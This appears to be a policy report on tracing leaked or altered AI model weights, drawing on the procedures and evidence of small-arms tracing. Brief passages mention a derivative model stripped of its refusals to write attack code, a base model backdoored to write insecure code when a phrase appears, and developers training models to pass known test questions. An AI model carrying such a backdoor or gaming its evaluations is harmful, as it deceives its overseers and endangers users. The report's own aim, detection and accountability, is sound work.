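Researchers have also tried to identify a model from its text alone, as police would have to if they had intercepted a gang's emails but never found the server running the model. One method needed only a few hundred tokens, about the length of a long email, but the developer had to repeat the last part of training several times on reshuffled text. Another took less computation but needed several hundred thousand tokens. Both require the developer to have kept the exact order of its training data, which few developers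 publish.

### Which tests can detect distillation

The word "distilled" in a model's name can mislead. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by taking Qwen and Llama models and training them further on answers from its own R1. Their weights therefore descend from Qwen or Llama, while R1 was their teacher. Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.999 for one of these models when compared with its Qwen base. This shows that the test still works after this kind of training, but doesn't show that it can identify R1 as the teacher.

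A student model trained from fresh random weights has no weight ancestor. Thakur and Khoury's distilled models scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models. That result is correct for a test of weight ancestry, but it means that no such test will detect a developer who copies a model through distillation.

Output tests have a better chance of identifying a student's teacher, because the student imitates the teacher's answers. Wu and colleagues found that the nearest neighbour of one R1-Distill model was another R1-Distill model, just ahead of its own base model. This may be because the two share a teacher, or because their Qwen base models are closely related. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test could in principle also detect a student, since the student's training depends on the teacher's training run, but their results are for fine-tuned models. For now, account records are better evidence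 than these tests.

### Pangu and Solar Open

People have used such tests to make accusations in two public disputes. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group measured the spread of the numbers in each layer's attention tables, which help the model decide which earlier words matter, and correlated the two models' profiles. The correlation was 0.927, which the group called extraordinary.

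Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said it had developed and trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and followed the licence terms for the open-source code it reused. An anonymous writer claiming to work on Pangu then alleged that the team had copied, but outsiders could not check the claim. No court or neutral laboratory has settled the matter.

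Chen and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on 27 pairs of models with no common origin. Five pairs scored above 0.927, and the highest, Llama-2-7B and a DeepSeek model, scored 0.956. Their calculation may differ in detail from HonestAGI's, but a score of 0.927 is weak evidence that one model derives from another, since nearly one in five of these unrelated pairs exceeded it. Huawei's model could still be a derivative, because heavy retraining could have lowered its score.

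The second dispute ended within days. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The accusation was serious because Upstage had built the model for a government programme that expected participants to train from scratch. The evidence was a cosine similarity close to 1 between the two models' layer-normalisation weights, a small set of numbers that rescale a model's internal values at each layer.

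Upstage responded by showing its training logs and intermediate versions of the model in a public session. It also argued that these weights are a tiny part of the model and look alike in unrelated models. The accuser apologised for publishing without enough checking.

Simple arithmetic supports Upstage's argument. Layer-normalisation weights are mostly positive and tend to cluster around a common value. Suppose that in both models they average 1 and vary independently by about 0.1. Their cosine similarity will be about

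1² / (1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99,

although the models have nothing to do with each other. Subtracting the average first brings the similarity down to about zero. Thakur and Khoury remove the shared diagonal for the same reason.

The outcomes differed more because of the records than because of the tests. Upstage could show its model at several stages of training, which would be very hard to fake for a company that had started from someone else's finished weights. A developer who wants protection against false accusations should keep such intermediate versions and publish their hashes when they are made.

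### How often a match is wrong

Both accusers lacked a measured false-match rate, meaning the share of unrelated models that the test would wrongly call related. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the seven unrelated models in the Llama-2 case, this gives about 35 per cent. The following rates are calculated from the published results for the other tests.

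| Test | Unrelated pairs, none matched | Highest false-match rate at 95% confidence, if the pairs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Centred residual signatures, Llama-2 | 7 | 35% |
| Centred residual signatures, small models | 24 | 12% |
| Refusal vectors | 28 | 10% |
| Spectral profile, derivatives against all others | 37 | 8% |
| Computational trajectories | 672 | 0.4% |

The last figure is too optimistic because the 672 pairs come from only seven families. Seven families make 21 different family pairs, and with 21 trials the bound is about 13 per cent. Testing ten more fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model against the same Qwen model adds very little information.

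However, the calculation does not account for how far apart the scores were. If the R tables of two unrelated models the size of Llama-2-7B resembled random tables, their similarity in one layer would typically be about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. CodeLlama's 0.336 is more than a thousand times that. The true rate is therefore probably far below 35 per cent, but this depends on unrelated models resembling random tables. The internal similarity scores above show that this assumption can fail badly for other measures.

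More trials alone cannot close the gap, because showing a false-match rate below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error, and far fewer developers than that have trained large models from scratch. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test avoids the problem because its error rate comes from the developer's own random shuffle, not from a collection of reference models.

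Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches when a developer searches a whole platform, as also happens with embedded fingerprints. With two million candidates and a false-match rate of 0.01 per cent, the developer should expect about 200 false matches. If it is looking for a single leaked copy and the test finds it, only about one match in 201 is correct.

The same test works well when descendants are more common. If 100,000 of the two million models descend from the developer's base model and the test detects 90 per cent of them, the roughly 190 false matches make up about 0.2 per cent of all matches. A developer counting its model's descendants can ignore these errors, but each could still lead to a wrongful takedown notice for the uploader.

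### What each use would need

Detectives looking for a lead need the least certainty. For the gang's server, a shortlist of two or three likely base models is useful even if the top-ranked one is wrong, because they can check each model against other evidence. An output test is good enough for this, as long as nobody treats its ranking as a finding.

A platform that searches its whole catalogue needs at least two stages. It could screen every upload with a test that takes little compute, then apply a different test, with access to the weights, to the flagged models. A second test with a false-match rate of 1 per cent would cut the 200 false matches to about two if the two tests' errors were unrelated. The errors would be related if both tests reacted to shared training data, so the second should measure something else. A person should review the remaining matches before the platform removes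 anything, and the uploader should have a chance to respond.

In a licence dispute or after a public accusation, someone independent of both sides should test the weights. The examiner should set the threshold before the test and publish the scores of as many unrelated models of the same design as possible. Civil courts commonly require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and a score far outside the range of the unrelated models could meet that standard. The claimant would also need dated hashes to show that its model came first, and the accused should be able to reply with training records, as Upstage did. By these rules, neither the accusation against Pangu nor the one against Solar Open was ready for publication.

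A lineage match should never be the only evidence for a criminal conviction. The false-match rates are too uncertain, and the prosecution would still have to prove who made the derivative and that this person knew where the weights came from. If the charge is leaking restricted weights, prosecutors would also need a mark unique to one recipient's copy.

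## Asking for a trace and getting an answer

A serial number or a lineage match usually points to records that someone else holds, often in another country, so investigators have to ask for them. For small arms, states agreed in the ITI on how to make these requests and how to respond to them. No such agreement exists for model weights, so police with a suspect model must rely on companies' goodwill and on the general rules for sharing criminal evidence.

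### What a request must contain

Each state names at least one point of contact for tracing and sends the details to the UN, which circulates them. Under paragraph 17 of the UN text, a state requesting a trace must explain why the weapon is illicit, giving the legal grounds and, if possible, the circumstances in which police found it. The state must also describe the weapon's marks, type and calibre, and say how it intends to use the answer.

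The legal explanation makes it harder to use a trace request to search through a rival's sales records, because the requester must already have a particular weapon. The statement of use lets the recipient judge where its answer will end up.

A state that receives a request must acknowledge it "within a reasonable time". It must then reply promptly with all the relevant information it has, subject to a few exceptions. It may ask for any information missing from the request. The ITI sets no deadline in days, and no body hears complaints about late answers.

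A request about weights could follow the same pattern.

| The request gives | For a rifle | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the item is illicit | The law it breaks and where police found it | The law that bans the model, or the developer's statement that it never released it |
| A description | Marks, type, calibre and photographs | The hash of every file, the configuration and the lineage scores |
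| The intended use | For example, a prosecution | A prosecution, a takedown or a warning to users |

The police wouldn't normally need to send the weights themselves, which is safer because each transfer of a dangerous model creates another copy. But if the weights carry a secret mark that only the developer can read, the police must either give the developer the file or get the secret needed to read the mark.

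### Grounds for refusing

Paragraph 22 lets a state delay or shorten its answer, or refuse to give one, if releasing the information would compromise a criminal investigation or break a law that protects confidential information. A state may also refuse if the requester can't keep the answer confidential, or for reasons of national security consistent with the UN Charter. It must give its reasons, and the requester may ask for clarification, which is the last step in the procedure.

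The state that supplies information can also restrict its use, for example by forbidding the requester to pass it on without consent. A requester that can't promise to respect such limits must say so in its request. Prosecutors in many countries must show their evidence to the defence, so an honest government will sometimes have to admit that it can't make this promise and risk a refusal.

A government that wants to refuse a trace request has a lot of control over these grounds, because it writes its own secrecy laws and decides what threatens its security. The duty to give reasons is still worth having, since a government that cites national security to protect the sales records of a few hunting rifles will look foolish, though this only puts pressure on states that care how they look.

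The same grounds for withholding information would cover most of what someone tracing model weights wants to know. A developer's list of recipients is commercially confidential, an uploader's account details are personal data, and the US and Chinese governments both treat advanced AI as a security matter.

### Interpol's part

Interpol, the international police organisation, acts as a go-between. Under paragraph 35 of the ITI, it may help with tracing operations, investigations and training if the state concerned asks. It usually can't complete a trace by itself because it doesn't hold the world's factory and dealer records.

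Interpol's main tool for this work is iARMS, a database that member countries use to record lost, stolen and trafficked guns and to send each other trace requests. The United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, citing Interpol, put the number of records at more than two million when he opened a UN meeting in June 2026. That is about 0.2 per cent of the world's firearms, but the database only has to cover guns that somebody has reported. Interpol also runs a network for comparing the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridges, and circulates notices about criminals' methods. According to the UN transcript, some states at the meeting praised joint police operations in which countries with very different equipment share intelligence as they work.

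A similar database of hashes for leaked weights would be cheap, though it would miss altered copies. Interpol might also be the wrong host. Its constitution forbids it to intervene in political or military matters, so it would be a poor channel if one government suspected another of stealing a model.

### Two answers for every five requests

The best public figures on how often requests succeed come from Conflict Armament Research. From 2015 to 2019 it sent 3,087 requests and received 1,238 formal replies, or 40 per cent. It sent 1,933 of these to governments and the rest to manufacturers, brokers and other companies. Seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the requests they received.

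A reply may not help much. The group sorts replies into those that give everything it asked for or more, those that give enough to continue, and those that give nothing useful. Most were in the middle category, and about a quarter of those led to a request to somebody further along the supply chain. At most about 320 replies can therefore have led to such a request, roughly one for every ten requests the group sent.

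A longer chain makes a trace more likely to fail because of an unanswered request, just as it does because of a lost record. Even if no records are missing, a trace that needs three answers in a row succeeds about 6 per cent of the time when each record-holder answers 40 per cent of requests, and about 86 per cent of the time when each answers 95 per cent.

These figures don't measure compliance with the ITI, because states have a duty to reply only to other states and Conflict Armament Research is a private organisation. Governments may answer each other more often. Even so, the group calls a lack of cooperation the greatest obstacle to understanding diversion, and the seven European states answered nearly every request without any duty to do so.

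Those states also benefit from trace requests. An exporting government learns from a request that a buyer has lost or passed on its weapons, which helps it decide on that buyer's next order. A manufacturer can learn that somebody is counterfeiting its products. In 2017 the group traced drones that Islamic State had modified to drop explosives. The manufacturer wouldn't share precise sales records, but it had already blocked the drones electronically from flying in Iraq and Syria. A publisher of open weights can't block copies of its model in this way.

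### The vote of June 2026

Rival states stay in the small-arms system, though they argue about nearly everything related to it. They meet every two years to review the Programme of Action and the ITI, and usually try to adopt a final document by consensus. The June 2026 meeting was mostly friendly until the last afternoon, when the United States and Iran objected to passages of the final document.

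The United States wanted separate votes on three paragraphs. One dealt with building poorer states' capacity, which it thought should depend less on donors. It feared that the second paragraph would encourage decisions on grounds other than merit, and that the third would imply a duty to share technology. Its delegate denied that the Programme of Action entails "any commitment to engage in technology transfers". Iran wanted the text to stress that the measures are voluntary and to address sanctions, and it objected to passages on maritime matters. Belgium, South Africa and others opposed voting paragraph by paragraph, and the meeting rejected this by 94 votes to 3, with 24 abstentions. Iran then asked for a vote on the whole document, which passed by 128 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The chair announced only the totals. The United States afterwards dissociated itself from at least a dozen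 paragraphs.

Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States*, by an observer from the Catholic peace movement, blames concerns "not directly related" to the arms trade. That is a fair description of the dispute over gender, but less so of the one over technology. A government without a digital register or a forensic laboratory can't answer a trace request even if it wants to, and some states had told the technical expert group that poorer countries lack even reliable internet access. The same problem would arise with model weights, since few police forces could run a lineage test on a large model without outside help.

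Neither objector attacked the duty to answer trace requests in the closing session. That is mildly encouraging, but we can infer little from it about whether either would answer a difficult request from the other.

### A leaked model: miqu

The leak of a Mistral model in January 2024 shows how far a company can trace restricted weights without a government's help. On about 28 January, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev posted files named "miqu-1-70b", and an anonymous user linked to them on the forum 4chan the same day. The Hugging Face page listed the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantised".

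Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on X. In his statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for leaking a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 for a few selected customers.

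Mensch called the leaked model "watermarked", but he didn't claim that each customer's copy had a different mark, or that the mark had led Mistral to the employee. Mistral had only a few early customers, so it could have found the source by asking them, or the employee could have confessed. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can trace a leak to one customer, but very weak evidence that embedded marks work.

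An outside investigator would have had to question several parties in turn. Hugging Face could have supplied the uploader's account details, which might have been only a throwaway email address. 4chan could have supplied at most an IP address. A lineage test might then have pointed to Meta, because some tests can identify even heavily retrained versions of Llama 2. Meta could truthfully have answered that it had published Llama 2 months earlier and knew nothing about the leak.

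Only Mistral knew who had received the retrained model. The customer could then have checked which of its staff had access. The trace ends with the employee, who took the file out of authorised hands. This is a complete trace in the ITI's terms, although Mensch publicly named neither the customer nor the employee.

Any mark could well have survived the copying. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether quantising the model had removed the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had shared a quantised version with partners. A third reported that people had already converted the files back to a 16-bit format several times. Nobody verified these comments, but storing rounded weights in a longer format barely changes their values, so a mark that survived the rounding should also survive the conversion.

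The trace didn't bring the model back, and Mistral didn't seem to want it back. Mensch joked on the page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to have the files removed. Mistral could be relaxed because the model was old. A developer that had lost its best model would have needed the platform to act within hours, well before anyone finished the trace.

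### An altered copy of a published model

Now suppose police in Portugal arrest a man for attacking a water company's computers. On his laptop they find a model that writes attack code and refuses nothing. The folder's name matches that of a Hugging Face page that the uploader has since deleted. A cached copy of the page lists a parent model, which a developer in South Korea had made from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B by removing its refusals.

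| Who the police ask | What they could learn | Where this line of enquiry ends |
|---|---|---|
| Their own examiners | The base model is Qwen3.8-27B | At Alibaba's public download page |
| Alibaba | When it released the model and under what licence | At the release, since anyone could download the files |
| Hugging Face | The uploader's account, network addresses and upload dates, and hashes of the deleted files | At a real person, or at a false name and a rented connection |
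| The developer in South Korea | How they removed the refusals | At their own public page |
| The suspect | Where he got the file, if he talks | At the deleted page |

Asking Alibaba, the model's manufacturer, for a trace is almost useless, because the examiners can confirm a match without Alibaba, or China, by comparing the suspect file with the public weights. Someone tracing a rifle would naturally ask the manufacturer first, because it often holds the only record of the rifle's first buyer.

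Hugging Face has the best records, but it is an American company, so the Portuguese police would probably need the American authorities to obtain personal data for them. Such requests often take months, and the company may delete its logs in the meantime. The first message should therefore ask the company to preserve the records, and the formal request can follow.

The American authorities might also ask what law the uploader broke. Under the ITI, a weapon is illicit if the law of the country where police find it says so. If a weights agreement copied that rule, a Portuguese ban would entitle Portugal to ask about an American who had done nothing illegal at home. Washington would be unlikely to accept that, because restricting publication raises free-speech objections. A shared list of forbidden models, limited to the clearest cases, would probably get more answers than a rule that lets each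 country define the offence.

Suppose the platform does answer and the account belongs to a student in Canada. The police now know who trained and uploaded the attack model. To find out whether the student also helped the attacker, they need ordinary evidence such as messages and payments.

Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that a Peking University scholar raised the same limit at a meeting that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May.

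### What Beijing and Washington have agreed so far

The two governments now have a place to discuss such cases. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" announced in September was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

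On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the channel as a way for them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. His description was not specific to open weights, but an attack using a modified open model could be a serious incident.

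Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

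The channel may also depend on the two men who created it. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised.

### What each side could send the other

Joint test methods are the most promising subject. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China after the presidents' Beijing summit in May, proposed a technical working group on open-weight models that might later agree on shared standards for the riskiest ones. They mainly argue that open weights need little trust, because researchers in either country can download the same file, run the same test and compare results, which nobody can do with a closed model.

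Both governments already run such tests separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models. In China, a government-affiliated institute evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the internet regulator has urged developers of open models to check them more carefully for security flaws. China issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025, partly in response to the global spread of open models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It proposes measures such as shared databases of risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

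Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons against the other's models. As a safeguard, both laboratories could test models from both countries and publish all the scores. They should keep some test questions secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

Lineage tests would be a good place to start. Their weakness is that there are too few independently trained models for measuring false matches, and the two countries train most of the large ones. The two countries could agree on a common reference set and threshold without giving away secrets, and an earlier agreement might have calmed the dispute over Pangu.

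The two sides could also exchange reports on dangerous derivatives. A useful report would give the file's hash, its probable base model, what it did and where investigators found it. Each side could then remove the file from platforms under its control. Hugging Face is unavailable in China, where people use sites such as ModelScope, so a takedown in one country may leave the file easy to find in the other. Reports should go out within days, and even then they would mainly help against unaltered copies.

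Base-model identification needs the least cooperation when the base is open, as the Portuguese case shows. Cooperation would matter for closed models. An American developer that suspected a Chinese company of using its stolen weights would need to examine the company's model, and the company would have strong reason to refuse. A neutral laboratory could run the test and report only whether the score passed an agreed threshold, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

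### The incentive to refuse

One can work out roughly when answering pays. Suppose that answering a request costs a government c, while receiving an answer is worth b. Each year it receives m requests and sends n. If one refusal would end the exchange for good, it does better by answering as long as

δ × n × b ≥ m × c,

where δ measures how much it values next year's benefits compared with this year's. With δ = 0.9 and equal numbers of requests, an answer need only be worth about 1.1 times what it costs to give one. If a government receives ten requests for each one it sends, an answer must be worth about eleven times the cost.

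China would probably be in the second position for questions about open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) notes that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and Qwen alone has more recorded derivatives than Google's and Meta's models combined. Foreign police would therefore ask about Chinese models far more often than Chinese police would ask about American ones. Makers of popular rifles face the same imbalance, but they learn from each request which buyers to stop supplying. Alibaba can't do this with Qwen because anyone can download the weights.

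Answering could also hurt Beijing politically. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, and compares this with the recriminations over Covid. Chinese officials faced some criticism of this kind on 20 November, when Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official who confirms that an attack tool descends from Qwen can expect the answer to appear in a speech or a sanctions notice.

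Chinese law may soon make it easier to refuse a trace request. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that commerce ministry officials have discussed limits on foreign access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones. Cheung and Wang add that officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or thefts of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. A Chinese developer that lost restricted weights might then hesitate to report the loss even to its own government, let alone help a foreign one.

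Washington has reasons to refuse too. Telling Beijing how an attacker used a model may reveal how American agencies found out, and many in Congress would object to helping a competitor. American companies would also resist handing over their lists of recipients, who are in effect their most valued customers.

China has a selfish reason to want incident reports. Webster says Chinese experts expect the Americans, whose best models are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. Beijing could then learn from American incidents before its own companies release comparable models. The United States would learn less about capabilities from China's reports, but it would gain a contact who could get a dangerous file removed from Chinese platforms.

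The exchange should therefore start with test methods and alerts about particular files, and leave requests for people's names to ordinary police channels. The two governments should also promise not to use the answers to assign blame publicly, much as paragraph 15 of the ITI lets a supplier of information restrict its use. This promise would be hard to keep after a serious attack, when each government would most want an answer from the other.

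## Judging whether tracing reduces harm

A trace request can get a prompt, complete answer without reducing harm. Suppose police trace a pistol fired in a shooting last week and learn that it was stolen from its lawful owner in 2009. That completes the trace, but it may not help them find the shooter. Even if it leads to an arrest, another shooting may be just as likely. A completed trace, a useful lead and less harm are separate results, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

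### How many seized guns states trace

The UN has an official measure of completed traces. Under the Sustainable Development Goals, states promised to reduce illicit arms flows significantly by 2030 (target 16.4). Indicator 16.4.2 is the share of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin or context an authority has traced or established. UNODA compiles it with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The formula in UNODC's *Firearms Trafficking* (2022) is

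(A + B + C) / (A + B + C + D + E + F + G).

Category A covers guns that police found recorded in their own national register, and category B covers guns whose last legal record was in a foreign register. Category C covers guns whose point of diversion the authorities established in some other way, such as through intelligence. The other categories are failures or unknowns. They cover guns with too little information to trace (D), guns whose traces are still pending (E), guns that no one tried to trace (F), and guns whose marking status no one recorded (G).

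Few states supply usable data on arms tracing. Between 2018 and 2023, 115 states answered the UN questionnaire at least once, but only 29 gave data that the UN could use for the SDG indicator, according to UNODC and UNODA's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024). Our World in Data's copy of the UN series, *Proportion of seized, found or surrendered arms* (2026), has at least one value from 2010 to 2024 for 43 countries, but none for the United States, China or Russia.

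*Measuring the Scope and Scale of Illicit Arms Trafficking* (Vázquez del Mercado, Scaturro and Goodwin, 2025) cites data from 14 countries in which authorities could establish the illicit origin or context of only 28 per cent of the arms in the listed categories. Countries with high success rates reported few seizures, while some with many seizures traced few of the arms. This may only be because police who seize few guns can investigate each one.

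Even an improvement in the indicator would be hard to interpret. The two UN offices say it measures how efficiently states respond to trafficking, because nobody can measure the flows directly. Vázquez del Mercado and colleagues add that a change in it could reflect changes in the market, in policing or both.

The formula also leaves out guns without a usable mark, such as home-made ones and those with erased numbers. Suppose a country seizes 1,000 guns, of which 300 have no usable mark. Police establish the origin of 210 of the other 700, so the indicator is 30 per cent. The next year, criminals switch to home-made guns, and 600 of the 1,000 seized guns have no usable mark. The indicator rises to 52.5 per cent even if police again trace only 210 guns.

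An advance copy of the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026), the Secretary-General's annual review, has entries for targets 16.3 and 16.5 but none for 16.4. *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a UNIDIR review of what states report, lists addressing the shortage of data as its first recommendation. Better data may come soon from a revised UNODC questionnaire, which records seizures, traces and the circumstances of recovery in more detail and is described in UNODC's *From 3D printing to drones* (2026). UNODC also plans a global study for 2027.

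### Leads from the American tracing centre

The best-known figures on useful leads come from the United States, where ATF (2026) reports that its National Tracing Center handles more than 600,000 requests a year and that roughly 75 per cent produce a lead police can use to solve crimes. The 75 per cent figure isn't comparable with the UN's 28 per cent, because an American trace normally ends at the first retail buyer, who may have sold the gun lawfully years before it became illicit.

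In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. ATF traced it to its original buyer, Robert Crimo III, whom police had not yet identified as a suspect, and police arrested him within hours. The trace led directly to the gunman because he had bought the gun himself.

In this fact sheet, ATF is arguing that its own tracing centre works. It chose the cases, and it doesn't define a lead or say how many leads ended in an arrest. It says that traces are critical to solving "thousands of crimes per year". Three-quarters of 600,000 requests is 450,000 leads, so even 9,000 solved crimes would be one for every 50 leads. That ratio may understate the centre's value, since police also trace guns taken from people already under arrest, and one trace may help a trafficking investigation years later. But the 75 per cent figure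 can't be used as a success rate for solving crimes.

### What happened when gun dealers came under pressure

Researchers looking for evidence on harm have mostly counted guns that police recover within a year of retail sale. Such a short time between sale and crime suggests that somebody bought the gun for a criminal. If pressure on dealers works, the number of these guns should fall.

The clearest case is one gun shop near Milwaukee. According to *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2006), it had sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from the city's criminals shortly after sale. In May 1999, after published trace data brought it bad publicity, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. The paper compares the trend before and after that date, with other series as a check, and estimates that the flow of new guns to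 the city's criminals fell by about 44 per cent.

Four years later Congress barred ATF from releasing most trace data to the public. A 2012 follow-up by Webster and others found that the number of guns from the shop that reached criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled after the ban. This is unusually direct evidence that access to trace data affects diversion, but it comes from a single shop, whose staff or customers may have changed in the same years.

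Chicago, Detroit and Gary put harsher pressure on gun dealers in the late 1990s. Undercover officers posed as illegal buyers, and the cities sued dealers they suspected of helping traffickers. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 59 per cent). The flow fell gradually in Detroit and didn't change significantly in Gary. It didn't change in the comparison cities either, so a national trend probably doesn't explain the fall in Chicago.

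A larger comparison found a bigger difference. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that researchers used traces from 54 American cities and counted a gun as trafficked if someone had bought it within a year of its recovery, unless the criminal was the buyer on record. In-state trafficking was 64 per cent lower where states regulated and oversaw dealers strongly, according to *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower*, a summary by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. The study's design is weaker because it compares places rather than periods, so some of the gap may come from other differences between strict and lenient states.

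Trace data also show that small numbers of sellers matter. According to *Federal legislation and gun markets*, American licensing reforms in the 1990s drove many dealers out of business, and those dealers had supplied about a third of the guns that police confiscated and traced. Gun crime fell sharply in the same years. The study is right to treat a link between the two as only a possibility, because much else changed in America during that decade.

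All these studies share a problem of scale. Around the time of one study in National Institute of Justice's *Illegal gun markets*, an article from the US Justice Department's research arm, only 13 per cent of recovered crime guns had been bought in the previous two years. If a city like that cut its flow of new guns by 46 per cent, it would at first remove only about

0.46 × 0.13 ≈ 6 per cent

of its crime guns. The effect would grow over time, because each new gun kept from criminals now is also an old gun they won't have later. Offenders could also make up the difference with older guns, and none of these results measures shootings.

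Traffickers can also change where they buy. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* recounts that after Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month in 1993, police in a Northeastern state were less likely to trace crime guns to Virginia than to other Southeastern states. Traffickers may have moved fewer guns, or they may have bought the same number in another state, such as Georgia. The article's own analysis of traces from 2010 to 2017 found that states with more gun laws supplied crime guns to fewer states and received them from more, which looks at least partly like traffickers buying elsewhere.

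### When the first buyer is not the offender

Critics of tracing point out that criminals seldom buy their guns in shops. In an August 2026 letter to a House committee about microstamping, which prints a code on cartridge cases when a gun fires, NIST argued that criminals get guns through theft, on the street or from friends and family, so a trace to the original buyer "may not lead directly to the perpetrator". *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, quotes the letter.

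About 200,000 American gun owners a year have a gun stolen, according to the survey in *Gun theft from private citizens in the US 2020–2024*. But theft accounts for only some crime guns. In California, owners had reported only 6 to 8 per cent of recovered crime guns as stolen, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, though some owners never report a theft. Many of the rest presumably passed through private sales, gifts and straw buyers, who buy a gun for somebody else.

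Defenders of tracing reply that many traces together can show a pattern that one trace can't. One crime gun from a shop may be bad luck, but fifty recovered within a year of sale are a reason to inspect the shop. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* reviews older trace studies, which found that a gun was more likely to turn up in a crime if guns its dealer had sold earlier had also turned up in crimes.

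In ATF's Atlanta case, a dealer reported in 2023 that young men were paying cash for military-style weapons in bulk. By tracing about 116 guns over the investigation, ATF found more straw buyers, other dealers who had sold the same weapons, and eventually a ring that smuggled guns to Mexico. Prosecutors charged nine people. Tracing could help find the ring whether or not the first buyers were the people who would fire the guns.

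The reply is convincing about dealers and routes, but it holds only if somebody acts on the pattern. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* reports that ATF audits an estimated 12 to 40 per cent of dealers in a given five-year period, and that most dealers it finds negligent or non-compliant keep their licences. The Milwaukee shop changed because of publicity and kept its licence.

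Pressure on buyers has produced less clear results. In a study that the National Institute of Justice describes, some gun buyers received a warning letter, and researchers followed the guns for 22 months. They found only one difference: buyers who got the letter were much more likely to report their guns stolen. Honest owners may have become more careful about reporting thefts, or straw buyers may have invented thefts to protect themselves.

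### What an authority could do after tracing a model

The gun studies suggest that the benefit of tracing comes from the response to a trace, so a government designing a scheme for weights should ask what it would do after a successful one. It could plausibly respond in five ways.

| Action | What the trace must establish | Value once copies have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the file from platforms | That the file is a forbidden or stolen model, or derives from one | Falls quickly, though removal still deters casual users |
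| Enforce a licence | The base model and the company using it | Mostly unchanged against a company that sells openly |
| Warn users | Which models descend from a faulty base | Rises with the number of copies |
| Hold the developer liable | The base model, and that the developer's choices contributed to the harm | Unchanged, because the aim is to influence the next release |
| Find the leaker | Which recipient's copy got out | Can't undo the leak but may prevent another |

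The sooner a platform removes a model file, the more downloads it prevents. Interest in a new model typically lasts six weeks. If downloads were spread evenly over that period, removal on day 3 would prevent about 93 per cent of them, and removal on day 35 would prevent about 17 per cent. Because interest peaks near the start, late removal would prevent even fewer.

Tracing open weights is probably most valuable for issuing warnings, because honest holders will want to cooperate. Suppose investigators trace a break-in to a company's programming assistant and find that its base model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Platforms could put a notice on the page of every known descendant, and companies could replace the model, without anyone needing a list of who downloaded it. The notice would not stop a gang from using the same model for fraud.

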